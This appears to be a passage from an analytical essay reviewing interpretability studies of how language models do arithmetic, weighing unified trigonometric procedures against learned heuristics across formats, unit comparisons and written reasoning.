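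These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A unit that responds to one direction on the ten-step circle is active for answers ending in, say, 5, and Nikankin et al. would label it a remainder heuristic. A unit that responds to the steadily growing part of the helix would look like a range heuristic. The two pathways that Lindsey et al. found also correspond roughly to these two parts. So researchers who examine a helix one unit at a time may see a list of heuristics. He et al. found something similar in modular addition, where the units performed the operation together although no single unit did.

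Researchers still disagree about whether a model applies one trigonometric procedure to all numbers in its range or uses many separately learned heuristics. A single procedure should make mistakes mainly because its angles are imprecise, while mistakes from separate heuristics should cluster where few of them apply. Turning off the units that are active for a question can't decide between these explanations, because both predict that the answers will get worse. Checking the same model for both patterns of mistakes would be a better test.

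### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If heuristics are tied to particular contexts, a model might need one set for "3 + 4" and another for a story about apples. Kumar and colleagues raised this worry when GPT-3 counted pencils and pens correctly but miscounted chickens and ducks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests this possibility inside three Llama 3 models by posing the same questions as symbols, word problems and Python code.

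The question format made a large difference to accuracy. The smallest model got 21 percent of multiplication questions right when they were written as symbols, 48 percent as word problems and 73 percent as code. The largest model got 75, 65 and 97 percent right, respectively.

The researchers ranked the most important units separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. To test these shared units, they set other units to their average activity. For addition and subtraction in the largest model, about 100 to 500 shared units per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the signal for the right answer. Removing the shared units quickly destroyed that signal, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units hardly affected it. The test covered only the hidden units in the later layers and left the attention mechanism and earlier layers intact.

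Naganna and colleagues also took questions that a model answered correctly in one format but incorrectly in another, and copied the shared units' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

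This experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. The copied units come from late layers, and many of them promote particular answers, so copying their activity from a successful run may just insert the right answer, regardless of what caused the original failure. There is better evidence that the formats share units when the model succeeds, which counts against the idea that these models learned addition separately for every context.

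The shared units had similar but not identical roles across formats. Only 54 percent of the shared units for addition, and 20 to 25 percent of those for the other operations, had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

The labels also show that this method can identify what a unit contributes to the answer without explaining how the model computed it. For addition written as symbols, nearly four-fifths of the labels in the largest model described the result, such as its range or last digits, and not the numbers being added. A unit that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 must already be receiving information about both numbers, but its label doesn't describe how the model combined them.

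### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a task in which two obvious cues can disagree. In this example, 110 is much larger than 1.2, but a meter is much larger than a centimeter. The correct answer depends on the margin

$$M = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

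where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units. The first quantity is larger if $M$ is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2, so $M$ is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. To find out why, the researchers fitted simple formulas to the strength of each model's preference for one answer over the other. For the smallest base model, comparing metric lengths, some of the formulas explained the following shares of the variation:

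| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The exact margin was bound to do worse on close comparisons because it hardly varies there. But that doesn't explain why two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, did so well on them. The model's preferences apparently depended heavily on these cues and little on how much larger the number or unit was.

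Sasaki and colleagues also altered the model's internal states. They could steer its answers more reliably by changing the differences between numbers and between units than by changing the two quantities on a common scale. That is weaker evidence for heuristics, because the two methods are mathematically equivalent:

$$(\log r_1 + \log s_1) - (\log r_2 + \log s_2) = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

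The left side converts both quantities and then compares them. The right side compares the numbers, compares the units and adds the results. The two methods are equally exact, so the interventions suggest how the model groups the information. The case for heuristics depends mainly on the success of the crude cues in the table.

The researchers say that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model and that their methods can't rule out exact computation.

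### Why would small networks do better?

Freeborn contrasts language-model arithmetic with the modular-addition network. In his view, the small network found a unified rule because it was trained specifically on a regular task, with weight decay. For language models, he argues, arithmetic is a minor part of predicting text, so heuristics are good enough and nothing pushes the models specifically toward compressing arithmetic. He adds that the models' input splits numbers into pieces, which obscures numerical structure.

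Models can use heuristics whether or not their numbers are split into pieces, so splitting doesn't explain the main evidence. Nikankin and colleagues studied numbers in a range where each one was a single symbol, as Freeborn mentions in a footnote to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Naganna and colleagues chose Llama 3 models because they represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single symbol. In the study of quantities, Qwen3 received numbers mostly one digit at a time and Olmo 3 mostly in groups of three, but both showed the same pattern.

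The way a model receives numbers affects how well it calculates. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) represents each number as one symbol built from its binary digits, and small language models could then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Unlike an arbitrary symbol for 347, that encoding also supplies numerical structure. However, the modular-addition network learned a rule even though it received arbitrary symbols.

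Freeborn's point about pressure is more plausible, but training on a single task isn't enough to make a network learn the rule either. Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, with one symbol for each square, and researchers still found local heuristics in it. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small transformers that were trained only on synthetic arithmetic and still didn't combine the component skills reliably.

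The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* reports that models with ordinary fine-tuning on multiplication struggled to connect digits that were far apart. Another model learned to multiply after training with written intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed. It represented digits with wave-like patterns similar to those in modular addition. For the ordinary models, the researchers proposed adding a training objective of predicting the running sums. Those models seem to have needed information about the intermediate steps rather than more pressure to simplify.

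The comparison between small networks and language models also has several confounds:

- **The task.** Addition modulo 113 is a small, finite task. Ordinary addition has no largest number, and a language model also has to handle other operations and formats.
- **Repetition.** The small networks went through the same questions thousands of times. A language model typically sees most of its training text once or a few times.
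- **Weight decay.** Developers commonly use it for language models as well, so its presence can't be the whole difference.
- **The method of analysis.** Nanda and colleagues looked for waves across the whole modular-addition network, while Nikankin and colleagues labeled individual units.

The last confound is the most serious. If researchers had labeled the units of a modular-addition network by the answers each unit promotes, they would probably have found remainder heuristics there too. A fairer experiment would train networks with the same architecture on the same sums, vary only the amount of other text in the training data, and analyze them all with the same method.

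### One pass or many

Most of these experiments required the network to answer immediately, in a single pass through its layers, so their results are a poor guide to what a language model can do when it writes out intermediate steps or runs a program. Freeborn also says that language models fail more often at arithmetic as the numbers get larger, but he cites a 2019 study, which is too old to describe models in late 2026.

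Writing out steps can let a model turn a limited skill into a general procedure. The result of adding one column of digits depends only on the two digits and whether there is a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A model could handle those cases with a lookup table and still add numbers of any length, as long as it wrote down each digit and carry and kept track of its place. The repeated procedure would then implement the general rule, even though each single pass used a patchwork of special cases.

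Small errors add up, however. A model that gets each column right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake will get a 100-digit sum right about 90 percent of the time. Writing out the steps also takes time. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* found in 2025 that leading models needed excessive amounts of written reasoning for basic calculations, so a weakness in single-pass arithmetic may lead to longer reasoning instead of wrong answers.

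In the study of quantities, a version of Qwen3 that reasons in writing often converted the units explicitly and correctly, sometimes in both directions. For easy comparisons, it sometimes just noted that one quantity was clearly larger. So one model can use an exact method for some questions and a heuristic for others.

A model doesn't always accurately describe how it calculated an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do in school, rather than the two pathways the researchers had found. It wrote that explanation after giving the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect the result, because they become input for later passes.

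Freeborn treats the whole working system as the agent, so written steps can count as part of its understanding if the system produces and uses them automatically. A built-in calculator would count on the same terms. The system would then contain a general rule for addition, but a programmer would have put it there. The language model would have learned only when to use the calculator and what to enter.
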